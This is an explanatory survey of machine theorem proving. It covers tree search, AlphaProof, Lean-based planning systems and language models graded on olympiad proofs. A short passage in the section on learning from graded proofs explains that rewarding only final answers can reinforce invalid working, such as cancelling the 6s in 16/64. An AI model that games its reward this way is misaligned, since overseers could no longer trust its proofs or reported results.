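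Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs such as AlphaZero made famous, keeps correcting its estimates. In each round it starts from the original goal and follows promising tactics down to a state it has not yet expanded. It expands that state, estimates its value and uses the result to update every tactic along the path. To choose between tactics, it compares

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*),

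where *Q* is the average value found after this tactic so far, *P* is the model's probability for it, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the total for all tactics at that goal, and *c* is a constant. Take *c* = 1 and a goal with nine visits. A tactic with *Q* = 0.5, *P* = 0.6 and eight visits scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.7. Another with *Q* = 0.4, *P* = 0.4 and one visit scores 0.4 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1.0, so the search tries that one next, despite its lower average. As visits accumulate, the average counts for more and the model's first guess for less.

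### When a goal splits in two

The tactic `induction k` creates two goals, and the theorem follows only if both are true. A proof for *k* = 0 does not establish the result for *k* = 1. The search needs only one successful tactic at each goal, but it must prove every goal that tactic creates.

When a tactic leaves several goals, ordinary Monte Carlo tree search follows only one of them in each round, as if an opponent had chosen it. Lample and colleagues warn that it can neglect a goal that looks easy but has no proof. Their hypertree search follows all the goals of a chosen tactic at once, so each round produces an outline of a complete proof. It scores a tactic by multiplying the estimated chances of proving its unfinished goals. If one goal has a 90% chance and another has 10%, the tactic scores 0.09. An average would give 0.5 and make a tactic that will probably fail look reasonable. Multiplying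 assumes that the chances are independent, which is a simplification.

When a proof step splits a goal into several that must all be proved, AlphaProof scores the split by its hardest goal. If one goal seems to need three more steps and the other twelve, the pair counts as twelve steps from a proof. The search favours the harder goal because time spent on the easier one would be wasted if the harder one had no proof.

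A prover has to keep goals together when they share a variable whose value has not been chosen. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) gives the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 by finding a number in between, which leaves the goals 2 ≤ *x* and *x* ≤ 5. A search that treated these goals independently could choose *x* = 7 to prove the first and make the second impossible.

The benefit of a value estimate seems to depend on the rest of the system. When Lample and colleagues removed theirs, their system solved 65.6% of a set of 160 identities, down from 78.1%. But Kripner and Straka cite BFS-Prover, whose developers argue that simple best-first search can outperform Monte Carlo tree search when a large pretrained model suggests the tactics and there is no trained value estimate. This may be because better suggestions leave fewer mistakes for a more sophisticated search to correct.

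### Prove, keep the successes, retrain

Human-written formal proofs are scarce, so these provers are also trained on proofs they find themselves. In expert iteration, the prover attempts a large set of statements, Lean checks its proofs, and the developers retrain the model on the ones that pass. The improved model then attempts the set again, and the cycle repeats. The statements don't need human-written proofs.

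Polu and colleagues tested this on about 25,000 Mathlib statements. Between the first and ninth rounds, the share the prover solved rose from 67.8% to 76.0%, and the average proof shrank from 4.8 steps to 4.0. The prover also improved on Mathlib theorems outside the set, where its success rate on a single attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. Using the same compute for more searches with an unchanged model helped much less.

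Another test used 5,600 machine-generated inequalities of varying difficulty. With retraining, the prover eventually solved six from the hardest level, although nobody had given it a sample proof at that level. Without retraining it solved none, however often it tried. The easier problems had served as a curriculum that prepared the model for harder ones.

GPT-f, the earliest of these systems, proved 56.2% of unseen theorems in Metamath, where the previous best was 21.2%. Jiang and colleagues note that Metamath's library accepted 23 of its shorter proofs. A later Lean version solved 29.2% of the miniF2F test problems with eight attempts at each. Polu and colleagues raised this to 36.6% with 64 attempts, using expert iteration that took about 2,000 days of computation on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Their prover could rarely chain more than two or three difficult steps, so it could not solve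 most olympiad problems.

HyperTree Proof Search reached 41.0% later in 2022, also with 64 attempts, after 1,360 A100-days of training. It updated the model every five minutes while the searches continued, instead of retraining in separate rounds. A shorter run of 230 A100-days reached 38.9%, more than Polu and colleagues had achieved with nearly nine times the compute.

### AlphaProof's network and training

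Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses the same basic loop on a far larger scale. Hubert and colleagues describe a network with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small for a language model and fits on a single good graphics card. The network takes a Lean proof state as input and outputs a list of possible tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain.

The developers first trained the model on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 pairs of states and tactics from Mathlib. To practise, a prover needs a new statement for each kind of mathematics it should learn, whereas a game program can always restart from the opening position. The team therefore collected about a million problems in ordinary language and used a specially trained version of Gemini to translate them into Lean. Because each problem could have many translations,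 this produced about 80 million formal statements.

On 50 representative IMO problems, the translator's first attempt succeeded 60% of the time overall and 33% of the time in combinatorics. Mistranslations mattered less in training than they would in a contest, because a mistranslated statement is still a definite mathematical claim that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. It chose between the two at random and learned from both kinds of success.

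A scheduling program selected the statements for AlphaProof to attempt. New statements and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time came up more often than those it always or never solved. The program allowed longer searches after repeated failures. During training, AlphaProof lost one point for each tactic it used, which encouraged short proofs.

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search that uses the rule for split goals described above. It samples more tactics at states it visits often, since the first batch may not have included the right one. If two tactics lead to the same state, it keeps only one.

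This part of the training took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. Translating the problems took another 100,000. The training meant that later searches needed much less compute. The finished system solved about 30% of past IMO problems outside geometry with only 300 rounds of search per problem, which earlier versions could not match even with far more rounds.

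### Learning from variants of the target problem

When a long search fails, AlphaProof can keep training for that particular problem, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. A Gemini model writes variants of the problem in Lean, such as special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and similar problems. A program adds more by changing individual assumptions or conclusions. Promising variants become starting points for new ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands.

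A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem together, using the same loop as in its main training. Each proof it finds changes the network a little, so proving a special case can make the network more likely to suggest the right tactics for the full problem. People do something similar when they try small cases first, but on a much smaller scale.

The team measured the effect of more compute on three sets of problems. The IMO set contains 258 past non-geometry problems whose statements include the answers, and the Putnam set contains 189 problems.

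| Method | Average compute per problem | miniF2F test | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved a third of the IMO problems with two minutes on one chip per problem, which is little compute by any of the yardsticks for what is reasonable. Going from two minutes to 12 hours multiplied the compute by 360 and added about 27 IMO problems. The last step, from 50 to 500 TPU-days per problem, added about 11. Over the whole set, that step took roughly 116,000 extra TPU-days, more than AlphaProof's main training had needed.

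At the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. Poor translations may have contributed to the low combinatorics score, since they gave the system fewer good exercises in that subject to learn from.

### The 2024 olympiad

Past IMO problems are an imperfect test because solutions circulate online. Hubert and colleagues removed Lean proofs of the test problems from AlphaProof's training data, but they acknowledge that the network may have seen ordinary-language discussions of some problems. The 2024 contest avoided this risk because they stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the problems came out.

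AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6, and AlphaGeometry2 solved Problem 4. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers marked the solutions under the contest's rules and gave all four full marks. The total of 28 points was silver-medal level, one point below gold. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest in the contest. Google DeepMind announced the result that July and published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

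AlphaProof failed to solve both combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. Problem 5 was hard even to state in Lean, and the experts still had no satisfactory version after the first day. AlphaProof trained for two to three days on variants of each problem it solved. That is elapsed time, so it does not show how many chips ran in parallel.

Checking Gemini's suggested answers was much quicker. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes on each of 500 candidates per problem. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. Problem 6 asks for the smallest whole number *c* such that, for every function *f* of a certain kind, *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) takes at most *c* different values. The answer is 2. To refute a larger candidate, a prover has to show that a smaller number works for every such function, which can be nearly as hard as solving the problem.

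### Writing the whole proof at once

Many provers write a complete Lean proof instead of searching tactic by tactic, often after reasoning about the problem in prose. Lean checks the proof at the end, and if it fails, the model starts again. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 all work this way, at least in their basic form.

Repeated sampling works well when the model has a reasonable chance of success on each attempt. If that chance is 1% and the attempts are independent, 32 attempts will produce at least one proof about 28% of the time. At 0.01%, 32 attempts will succeed only about 0.3% of the time, and the model would need thousands of attempts to be likely to find a proof.

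Tree search should have an advantage on long proofs because it can keep the good steps. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and the model has an even chance of getting each one right. If it samples whole proofs, it succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. A prover that samples four tactics at every step, and can always tell which one is right, finds all ten steps more than half the time with 40 tactics. Real value estimates are far less reliable, so the actual advantage is smaller.

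Writing the whole proof at once lets the model plan the argument before choosing the first tactic, and lets developers use an existing language model without building a system to manage thousands of Lean states. But the model has to work out for itself what remains to be proved after each line, as Kripner and Straka point out, whereas Lean provides this information to a step-by-step prover.

On miniF2F, such provers come close to AlphaProof. Hubert and colleagues list 80.7% for Kimina-Prover and 88.9% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and Kripner and Straka give 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2 with 32 attempts. The gap is much larger on Putnam problems. Kimina-Prover solved 1.6% of AlphaProof's Putnam test set and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3%, while AlphaProof solved 27.9% with two TPU-minutes per problem. AlphaProof's much more extensive training on formal problems may explain more of this gap than its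 tree search does.

### Small open provers

Few research groups could repeat AlphaProof's training. Kripner and Straka built NanoProof, a small prover with a similar search, and released its data, code and trained network. The 1-billion-parameter network took about 16 hours to train on four A100s and another 45 hours on four AMD accelerators. NanoProof solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts per problem, more than HyperTree Proof Search did, with about one-ninetieth of the compute. It is still too weak for IMO or Putnam problems.

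Machine-made proofs can also be messy. One of the project's proofs, that *x*² + 49 = (*x* + 7*i*)(*x* − 7*i*), used 30 tactics, most of which rearranged terms needlessly. A clean-up program removed all but three. During development, the search also found 12 invalid proofs. An older tool for running Lean step by step had accepted them because it did not have the kernel check each step. The developers fixed the problem and now recheck every finished proof separately.

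*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that writes whole proofs. The smaller version, with 4 billion parameters, solves 86.1% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts at each. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, solves 82.4% with the same number of attempts. A 32-billion-parameter version of Pythagoras-Prover solves 93.0% of the miniF2F test problems and 93 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench.

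Part of the small model's ability comes from larger models. Leang and colleagues used Goedel-Prover-V2 to write many of the proofs in its training data, and a model with 235 billion parameters to help create simpler problems. They then expanded the whole collection once, in advance, with simplifications, generalizations and other variants, similar to those AlphaProof generates for a single target. Users of the finished prover therefore benefit from the variants without having to generate them again.

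They also applied the same kinds of changes to the miniF2F test problems, and every prover they tested scored lower on the altered set. Some of the variants may be harder, but the drop also suggests that the provers partly depend on the familiar wording of the originals.

### Tree search against plain sampling

A fair comparison of whole-proof generation and tree search would give both the same model and the same compute. One of the closest tests uses DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an older model that can use either method. *REAL-Prover* (2025) lists its miniF2F score as 60.2% with 102,400 whole-proof samples, and 63.5% with tree search and a budget of 32 × 6,400, or 204,800. The difference is about eight problems, but the tree search had twice the nominal budget, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

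Comparisons between different systems are even less conclusive. BFS-Prover-V2, a step-by-step prover with 32 billion parameters, scores 86.1% on miniF2F, compared with 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 93.0% for the larger Pythagoras-Prover. These systems differ in training and number of attempts, and a budget counted in tactics is hard to convert into one counted in whole proofs. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether tree search with a small model can compete with a large general language model at equal compute.

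Better evidence for the value of Lean's feedback comes from *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 Putnam problems. The model either wrote up to 50 independent proofs for each problem or revised its previous attempt using Lean's error messages. Revision solved far more problems with the same number of attempts, and contributed more than any other feature tested. Independent attempts helped mainly with the easier problems and almost never solved the hardest ones.

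When revising, the model may repeat old mistakes, so Requena and colleagues let it keep short notes on what it had learned. With these notes, it solved 7% more problems at a 20% lower cost than when it was shown its last five attempts in full. None of these settings used a search tree, so feedback can bring large gains even when the model follows a single line of attempts.

Some newer systems search over whole proofs instead of single tactics. *Compile to Compress* (2026) describes a prover that, at each attempt, either starts a new proof or repairs any earlier failed one. If it chooses at random, the number of separate starts and the length of the longest chain of repairs grow slowly with the number of attempts, so it divides its effort between new ideas and old ones. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), the language model reads the results so far and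 decides where to continue, without visit counts or a separate value estimate. It can still try several tactics at once on a difficult goal and delegate parts of the proof to other agents.

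## Planning the proof: lemmas, sketches and who should decide them

A plan breaks a long proof into lemmas, smaller claims that a prover can establish separately, so each search stays short. Both formal provers that solved five problems from the 2025 IMO used lemmas. More recent results suggest that strong language models no longer need a program to impose a plan on them.

### What a plan saves

The earlier proof of 20 steps, with 30 possible steps at each point, has about 3.5 × 10²⁹ paths. If somebody supplies the right halfway statement, the prover needs two proofs of ten steps each, with 2 × 30¹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁵, paths in total. A computer that tries a million paths a second would need 37 years instead of 10¹⁶ years, and a million such computers would need 20 minutes. With four lemmas of five steps each, there are fewer than 100 million paths, which one computer could try in under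 two minutes.

A false lemma can cancel out all the work saved. If the prover tries all 30¹⁰ paths of ten steps and finds no proof, the lemma could be false, or its proof could be longer. Trying eleven steps takes 30 times as much work as trying ten. By the time the prover has tried every path of 20 steps, it has done as much work as a direct search for the original proof and has still proved nothing. Work on a true lemma can also be wasted, if the main claim doesn't follow from it.

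Using more lemmas makes each search shorter but adds chances for a mistake. If each lemma has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a plan with two lemmas is sound 81% of the time and a plan with ten only 35%. A good planner therefore has to find bad lemmas early and repair them without discarding the rest of the plan.

Proof planning is much older than language models. Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh proposed it in 1988, mainly for proofs by induction, many of which follow a similar pattern. He described each standard move by when it applies and what effect it should have, so that a program could chain moves into a plan before working out the details. Later versions added "critics", which analysed why a plan had failed and suggested a repair, such as a new lemma. But people had to write the moves by hand, so the method worked best on familiar kinds of proof.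 A language model can suggest a lemma for a problem nobody has prepared it for.

### From an informal draft to a formal outline

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for many later systems. In this method, a person or a language model first writes an informal proof. A language model then turns it into a formal outline that states the intermediate claims but leaves gaps in place of their proofs, and an automated prover tries to fill the gaps.

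One of their examples is to show that 10*a* ≤ 28*a*² + 1 for every real number *a*. The informal proof completes the square. They worked in Isabelle, but a shorter outline of the same proof in Lean could look like this:

```lean
example (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a^2 + 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - 5/28)^2 := by sorry
  have h2 : 0 ≤ 28 * a^2 - 10 * a + 25/28 := by sorry
  linarith
```

Each `have` introduces an intermediate claim, and each `sorry` marks a gap. The first claim is true because squares are never negative, and multiplying it by 28 gives the second. The tactic `linarith` then derives the goal, since 25/28 is less than 1. The only idea in the proof is the choice of 5/28, which the outline supplies.

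The team used Codex, an OpenAI language model, to write the outlines, with up to 100 tries per problem. The hammer Sledgehammer and 11 common tactics filled the gaps in them. On the test half of miniF2F, these tools solved 20.9% of the problems without an outline, 39.3% with outlines based on human proofs, and 38.9% with outlines based on drafts by Google's language model Minerva. A draft could be useful even if it contained mistakes, because Isabelle checked the final proof.

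In further tests, the score was 34.0% without an informal draft, so the formal outline accounted for more of the gain than the draft did. When Codex had to fill the gaps itself, the score fell to 30.3%. Some of the improvement may have come from having 100 tries. The method could not repair an outline, so an outline failed if the prover could not fill even one gap.

### Keeping the lemmas and repairing the plan

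*Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's prover for the 2025 IMO, a model that writes lemmas first and then a main proof that uses them. Lean checks each lemma separately, and the program stores those that pass in a pool. If the main proof fails, later attempts can still use these lemmas, even if they take a different route.

Seed-Prover has three levels of effort. At the lightest, the model revises each attempt 8 to 16 times using Lean's error messages, which takes an hour or two. That was enough to prove Problem 2 of 2022, which otherwise required a budget of 8,192 separate attempts. The middle level gives each difficult lemma its own round of attempts and revisions. On PutnamBench, the light level solved 201 of 657 problems, and adding the middle level raised this to 331.

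The heaviest level explores the problem before settling on a plan. The model proposes about 5,000 conjectures, and the program tries to prove or disprove each one. In a problem about an unknown function, for example, the model may propose that the function is periodic or never takes the same value twice, before it is clear how this would help. After several days, the pool contains thousands of facts. The program ranks them and gives the best few hundred to the model for the main proof. Lemmas that the prover had rarely managed to prove were often the crucial ones. By contrast, an informal draft needs at least a rough idea of the whole proof from the start.

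At the 2025 IMO, a separate geometry program solved Problem 2 in two seconds, Seed-Prover's middle level solved Problem 5, and its heaviest level solved Problems 3 and 4. The proof of Problem 1 arrived after the deadline, so the official result was four problems. On 155 past IMO problems, Seed-Prover solved 72 of 85 in algebra but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics.

Its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, combines lemmas and revision with library search and outlines based on informal drafts, according to Requena and colleagues. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists Seed-Prover 1.5's PutnamBench score as 87.9%.

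Hilbert, which Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025) present in *Hilbert*, can break its lemmas into smaller lemmas. It combines a prover model trained for Lean with a general language model that does the planning. The procedure is as follows:

1. The prover tries the theorem four times.
2. If it fails, the planner searches Mathlib for relevant facts, writes an informal proof and turns it into a Lean outline.
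3. Lean checks that the theorem follows from the lemmas in the outline, before either model tries to prove them.
4. The prover tries each lemma four times.
5. If a lemma remains unproved, the planner judges whether it is true and correctly stated. If not, the planner revises the outline.
6. Otherwise the planner tries to write a short proof itself. If that fails, it treats the lemma as a new theorem and goes back to step 2.

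Step 3 takes very little compute and catches lemmas that are useless together. It can't catch a false lemma, so step 5 is necessary.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner and Goedel-Prover-V2 as the prover, Hilbert solved 99.2% of the miniF2F test problems. The prover alone solved 74.6% in four attempts. Replacing the prover with one that solved 61.3% alone lowered Hilbert's score to 98.4%. Replacing the planner with a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, lowered it to 90.8%. The planner seems to have mattered more than the prover, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for a better prover to help. Hilbert also solved 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems.

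Chung and colleagues argue that splitting lemmas repeatedly can waste effort if the overall strategy is wrong. Goedel-Architect therefore keeps the whole plan in one file, called a blueprint, which lists every definition and lemma and the earlier results each lemma may use. Provers work on the lemmas in parallel. When a prover fails, it must report whether the lemma seems false or merely too hard, and suggest a correction. A language model then revises the blueprint, keeping the lemmas that already have proofs.

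The task in a 1971 Putnam problem is to prove that if *n*ᶜ is a whole number for every positive whole number *n*, then *c* is a non-negative whole number. The blueprint included a lemma that a function *f* has the form *f*(*n*) = *n*ᵏ if it takes whole-number values, never decreases and satisfies *f*(*mn*) = *f*(*m*)*f*(*n*). The prover disproved it with the function that is always zero. The next version of the blueprint added the condition *f*(1) = 1, which excludes that function.

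Another false lemma came from a convention in Lean's library. Doubling a number adds a 0 to the end of its binary form, and the lemma placed the 0 at the end of the list of digits. But the library lists the last digit first, so the 0 belongs at the front. The prover found a counterexample at 5, and the revision corrected this lemma and the ones that depended on it. Across PutnamBench, the provers disproved at least one lemma in 292 of the 672 problems.

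A true lemma may just need splitting. In a problem from 1985, the prover had to show that a polynomial starting with *x*⁵ and having five different whole-number roots must have at least three nonzero coefficients. It ran out of budget but suggested separate cases:

- *x*⁵ has only the root 0.
- *x*⁵ + *ax*ᵏ with *k* at least 2 has 0 as a repeated root, so its five roots cannot all be different.
- *x*⁵ + *ax* = *x*(*x*⁴ + *a*) has at most three whole-number roots.
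- *x*⁵ + *a* has at most one.

The next blueprint made each case a lemma, and the provers then proved them all.

Goedel-Architect runs on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model. It solved 200 PutnamBench problems with the first version of each blueprint. Allowing up to 16 revisions raised the total to 508, so most of the successes depended on revising the blueprint. The average cost with revisions was $0.44 per problem.

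Two further tests seemed to show that planning was essential. On a random sample of 200 PutnamBench problems, the same model working alone with Lean and a library search solved 54.5% in 32 attempts per problem, while Goedel-Architect solved 76.0%. The team also gave Goedel-Architect informal proofs from Gemini 3.1 Pro for nine competition problems it had failed to solve in 4 to 12 runs each, and it then solved all nine. But Gemini is a different model, so this test doesn't separate the benefit of having a draft from the benefit of a second model's ideas.

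### Aristotle and AxiomProver

*Aristotle* (Harmonic, 2025) describes a system that combines a planner, which produces lemmas, with a tactic-level search program for Lean. The system also has a separate geometry solver.

The search resembles AlphaProof's, but Aristotle's model has more than 200 billion parameters, compared with AlphaProof's 3 billion, and it can reason in prose before each step. A step may contain several tactics and a comment in ordinary language that helps the model follow its earlier reasoning. The search can also try to disprove a goal and abandon the goal if it succeeds.

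The search accepts any Lean file with gaps, including an outline from the planner. To make an outline, the planner writes an informal proof, rewrites it as a series of lemmas with very short proofs, translates the lemmas into Lean and corrects any errors Lean reports. If the search fails to prove the theorem, the planner receives the list of lemmas, each marked proved or unproved. It keeps the proved lemmas and writes new ones. It is instructed to consider both likely causes of failure, a bad strategy and lemmas that are too large.

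For the IMO, Harmonic ran many copies of this process in parallel. It also retrained the search model between attempts, using the searches on the main problem and on all the lemmas. Experience with a lemma from one plan could then help prove lemmas from another. AlphaProof needs problem variants generated for this kind of training, whereas Aristotle can use the lemmas already in its plans.

The geometry solver, Yuclid, is a faster version of the DDAR engine behind AlphaGeometry. It first uses the coordinates of the diagram to find which rules could apply, so it doesn't waste time on the others. It also handles equations between squared lengths, which lets it use Pythagoras' theorem and the fact that *AB* is perpendicular to *CD* exactly when

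*AC*² + *BD*² = *AD*² + *BC*².

Given ready-made diagrams, Yuclid solved 17 of the 30 problems in the standard geometry test without adding any points. It took about 0.4 seconds on one processor core.

Aristotle solved Problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 IMO and failed on Problem 6, the hardest. Five complete solutions were enough for a gold medal that year.

Aristotle's solution to Problem 4, about a sequence of whole numbers, shows how the formal and informal parts work together. One informal draft stated that a sequence became strictly decreasing and then concluded that it must eventually be constant, a contradiction. The error came from confusing sequences that always decrease with sequences that never increase. Aristotle corrected it while writing the formal proof and kept the main idea. In Problem 5, a two-player game, it introduced the function *f*(*k*) = *k*√2/(2*k* − 1), which does not appear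 in the problem but became important to the proof.

A year later, Axiom Math's AxiomProver produced checked Lean proofs for all six problems of the 2026 IMO. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) lists AxiomProver's total time as 1,496 minutes, about 25 hours, but gives no price. The paper describes AxiomProver as a system for formalizing mathematics more generally. We can't tell from its perfect score how much explicit planning contributed. Moalla and colleagues gave Axiom's Lean statements to their own system, h1, which has no built-in planning procedure and also solved all six.

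### A simple loop

The h1 team, mostly working at Meta, wanted to know whether planning systems succeeded because of their plans or because of stronger models and more computation. They built a simple harness, a program that gives a language model tools and feedback and controls when it stops.

The model edits a Lean file, and after each edit Lean returns any errors and the remaining goals. The model can also search Mathlib and test short pieces of code. When it submits the file or reaches the turn limit, SafeVerify checks the proof. If the proof fails, a second call to a language model summarizes what worked and what went wrong, and the first model continues from the same file with this summary. The loop ends when SafeVerify accepts a proof or the money runs out. The harness does not require an informal draft, a list of lemmas or a particular order of work.

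The table compares h1 with systems that add more structure. Costs are averages per problem.

| Test | Main model | More structured system | h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, 672 problems | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect: 508, $0.44 | 508, $0.46 |
| PutnamBench, larger budget | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect with drafts: 597, $1.47 | 598, $1.08 |
| PutnamBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Goedel-Architect: 642, $5.80 | 642, $6.32 |
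| Putnam 2025, 12 problems | Claude Opus 4.5 | Numina without its informal prover: 4 | 7 |
| Putnam 2025, 12 problems | Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 12 | 11 |
| FormalQualBench, 23 theorems | Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 10 | 9 |
| Six open Erdős problems, one attempt each | Gemini 3.1 Pro | AlphaProof Nexus: 71.7% on average | 68.8% on average |

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the results differ by one problem out of 672, which is too small a difference to matter. The price difference is uncertain because Moalla and colleagues ran DeepSeek on their own machines and estimated what the same work would have cost through its paid service. Goedel-Architect also used the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro for some of its drafts and, in the third row, as a second model alongside Gemini. Still, h1 reached almost the same score without a blueprint or an informal draft.

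This weakens the earlier evidence from Goedel-Architect. DeepSeek V4 Flash working alone solved 54.5% of the sample there, but in h1 it solved 89.0% of the full benchmark. The blueprint therefore did much better than one simple method but no better than an improved one. Part of the difference comes from h1's summaries between rounds, since it solved 598 problems with them and 554 without.

A simple loop can also perform poorly. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, the minimal agent of Requena and colleagues solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69. The minimal agent rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 makes small edits and gets the result immediately. For these models, a good connection to Lean seems to matter more than a prescribed plan.

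For Problem A5, the hardest of the 2025 Putnam contest, Numina's system used a coordinating program that assigned the blueprint, the outline and the proofs to separate agents, with a hint from GPT-5.2 and a budget of $1,000. In h1, GPT-5.2 working alone solved all twelve problems of the contest, including A5 for $81.52. The two systems used different models, however, as Numina relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.5, with help from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. When both used only Opus 4.5, h1 solved seven problems and Numina four.

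MerLean, which splits a theorem into smaller and smaller parts, did slightly better than h1 with the same model. On the 2025 Putnam problems, h1 caught up by retrying the one problem it had missed. On FormalQualBench, a set of theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam, MerLean stayed one theorem ahead but spent an average of $118 per success, compared with h1's $44. MerLean proved the deciding theorem, which is from group theory, in just over three hours with a plan of 32 parts. With the same model, h1 failed to prove it in eleven attempts that took $6,000 and 255 hours in total.

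AlphaProof Nexus, from Google DeepMind, develops many proof outlines at once. Language models rate the outlines, and several provers, including AlphaProof, try to fill the gaps. On five of the six Erdős problems, 82.5% of h1's attempts succeeded, at an average of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for AlphaProof Nexus. On the sixth, Problem 125, AlphaProof Nexus succeeded in half its attempts, while all 16 of h1's attempts ended because Lean ran out of time. Moalla and colleagues attribute these failures to h1's connection to Lean, so they may have little to do with planning.

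They count only two exceptions among 707 problems, Problem 125 and the theorem from group theory. h1 proved the theorem too when it used the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, but MerLean might also improve with a stronger model.

### Who makes the plan

These results don't show that planning is useless. h1's instructions advise the model to break a complex proof into lemmas, sketch the structure with `sorry`, and prove the pieces separately. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* uses a similar method but enforces it with a program. One of h1's accepted proofs has 7,124 lines, and a model probably couldn't write it without dividing the work somehow.

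The data support the narrower conclusion that a strong model with good feedback from Lean usually doesn't need a program to decide the plan. The model can choose when to introduce a lemma, and it can change its approach without a separate planning stage.

The most natural explanation is that the model now plans for itself, but the h1 experiments don't test this directly. On the six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions. But the detailed instructions also describe the tools, forbid cheating and tell the model not to give up, so the advice about lemmas may explain only part of the gain. A direct test would remove only that advice, or forbid the model to state intermediate claims, and count the proofs it still finds.

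A fixed plan can also save time when several provers work on different lemmas at once, whereas h1 works on one file in sequence. Numina took about 65 hours in total to solve the twelve Putnam problems, and h1 with GPT-5.2 took about 161. Faster models may explain some of that difference, but in a contest with a deadline, the difference in time could matter more than the price.

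## Language models that write proofs in ordinary language

A language model that writes proofs in prose does not get the error messages that Lean gives a prover when a step fails, and the early results were poor. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) describes a test of eleven reasoning models on that spring's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six proof problems. Most could not solve more than one, although similar models already matched top contestants in competitions that require only a numerical answer. By July 2026, language models were scoring full marks on the IMO.

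The first USAMO problem shows why proofs are harder than answers. It takes two positive whole numbers *k* and *d*, and asks for a proof that for every large enough odd *n*, the digits of *n*ᵏ in base 2*n* are all greater than *d*. For *k* = 2,

*n*² = (*n* − 1)/2 · 2*n* + *n*,

so the digits are (*n* − 1)/2 and *n*, and both exceed *d* once *n* is greater than 2*d* + 1. In base 14, for example, 7² has the digits 3 and 7. A model can compute thousands of examples and describe the pattern, but it has to prove the claim for every *k*. The marking scheme that Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, quote gives one point for a formula for each digit.

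### Learning from graded proofs

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. It learns to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Scoring is easy when the answer is a single number. An OpenAI statement quoted by Willison contrasts the AIME, an American school contest with answers from 0 to 999, with IMO proofs, which run to pages and take experts hours to grade.

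Training a model by checking only its final answers can reward bad mathematics. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 is an invalid step that gives the right answer, 1/4, so a model that did this would get the full reward and become more likely to do it again. Training a model to write proofs therefore requires a grader that checks the working.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) point out in *QED-Nano* that Google and OpenAI have disclosed little about how they trained their 2025 models. Moshkov and colleagues published a much more detailed recipe for their 2026 IMO entry. They trained two specialist versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model from NVIDIA.

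The first specialist learned by imitation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model, wrote proofs for 15,879 hard problems and revised the unsuccessful ones up to three times. The team also collected judgments of these proofs and assessments of whether those judgments were reliable. Filtering left 414,890 examples, of which about 70% were used to train the specialist to judge and only 14% were first attempts at a proof.

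The team trained the second specialist by reinforcement learning, with another model grading its proofs. They chose 9,597 problems that the original Nemotron had solved in one, two or three out of four attempts. The model being trained then made 16 attempts at each. It learned from how each attempt compared with the others on the same problem. If four of the 16 proofs score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so a good proof is 0.75 above average and a bad one 0.25 below. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, there is no difference to learn from, so problems of medium difficulty are the most useful.

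### Gold-medal scores in July 2025

At the 2025 IMO, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved Problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points, exactly the minimum for a gold medal according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Both wrote their proofs in prose within the contest's time limits, without tools or internet access.

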